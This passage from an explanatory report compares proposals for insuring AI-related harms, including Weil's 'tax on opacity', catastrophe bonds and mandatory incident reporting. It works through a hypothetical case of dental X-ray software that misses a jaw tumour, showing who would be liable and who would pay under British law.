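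Under this proposal, insurers would charge more for systems that are difficult to evaluate, which Weil describes as "a tax on opacity". A developer can reduce that charge by opening its system to testers, but a dental practice doesn't control the model, although it could switch to a more transparent supplier if one existed. Weil also argues that a developer that can't afford its premium should slow down or change course. This argument is harder to accept for a small practice whose premium is high because the insurer knows little about its software.

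Weil accepts that insurers have too little at stake to price the most extreme catastrophes, because these could bankrupt them. One option, described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), is to make leading developers share liability for a disaster that any of them causes. The post suggests that developers might respond by forming mutuals, as many of the largest US law firms have done. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. Weil has also proposed punitive damages for near misses. If near misses were 100 times as common as a £10 billion disaster, adding £100 million to each award would make developers pay for the larger risk in advance. This would fail if the disaster happened without any near misses first.

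Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report risks and incidents, because they fear that insurers would help customers avoid lawsuits without preventing much harm. They acknowledge that regulators also struggle to decide which safeguards to require, but a regulator can at least demand data from everyone.

| Proposal | Who would have to insure | Main purpose | Likely effect on a missed dental lesion |
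|---|---|---|---|
| Faure and Li | Whoever controls the activity, if it might be unable to pay | Compensation and better incentives | A small practice's insurer or guarantor pays if the practice is liable |
| Weil | Leading AI developers | Checks by insurers that could lose money | Little, unless the tool uses one of their models and that developer is liable |
| Trout | A few leading developers, for catastrophes | Preventing disasters | None |
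| Schwarcz and Wolff | Nobody new | Better data and regulation | No payment, but other practices might hear about the fault |

Dental software falls between the risks that Schwarcz and Wolff consider easy to insure and those they consider hard. Like a self-driving car, it does a narrow task and testers can measure its performance, but a lesion it misses can stay hidden for years.

### One dental practice and one missed lesion

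Suppose a small company owns a dental practice and pays £300 a month for software that marks problems on X-rays. A self-employed dentist there takes an X-ray of a woman's whole jaw. The software marks two cavities but misses a dark patch in the lower jaw, and the dentist fills the cavities. Two years later, the patch turns out to be a benign but destructive tumour, and surgeons have to remove part of her jaw. Her losses come to £200,000.

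Under present British law, who pays would depend on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who is probably liable | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The patch was visible, but the dentist trusted the software | The dentist, and possibly the practice | The dentist's insurer, or a defence organisation if it agrees to help |
| The practice used the software on a type of X-ray that the developer had warned against | The practice, and possibly the dentist | The practice's insurer, unless the policy excludes the claim |
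| The developer knew that an update missed such patches, and a competent dentist could not have seen this one | The developer | The developer or its insurer |
| Nobody was careless | Nobody | Nobody |

The dental indemnity rule already helps with the first case. Dentists' cover must suit the risks of their work, so a dentist who relies on AI arguably needs cover that doesn't exclude it. Requiring deployers to insure would help most in the second case. It would help in the third only if the practice's insurer had to pay first, and in the fourth only under strict liability.

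Suppose the practice's insurer has to pay first, and a court later assigns 50% of the blame to the dentist, 20% to the practice and 30% to the developer. The insurer pays the woman the full £200,000, however much it later recovers from the others. It recovers £100,000 from the dentist's indemnity provider. The developer's share is £60,000, but its contract limits its liability to a year's fees, so the insurer gets only £3,600. The insurer is left paying £96,400, although the practice's share was £40,000. If the dentist's defence organisation declines to help, the insurer has to pursue the dentist personally and may recover much less.

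Each insurer would also see a different part of what happened. The dentist's provider could learn whether the dentist had missed lesions before, at other practices and with other software. The practice's insurer could ask for logs showing the software's version and settings, how many X-rays it had analysed, and whether the dentist opened the image before seeing the software's marks. The developer's insurer could compare complaints from many practices, but only those that reached the developer.

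Suppose 2,000 practices use this software and each of five insurers covers 400 of them. In a normal year, missed lesions lead to five claims, an average of one per insurer. A bad update then adds ten more, so each insurer receives three. An insurer that expects one claim will get three or more by chance about one year in 12, so none of the five has much reason to investigate. If they pooled their records, they would see 15 claims where they expected five, which would happen by chance less than once in 4,000 years. Pooling would work only if every claim form recorded the software and its version, including the forms used by dentists' own indemnity providers, which would probably handle many of these claims.
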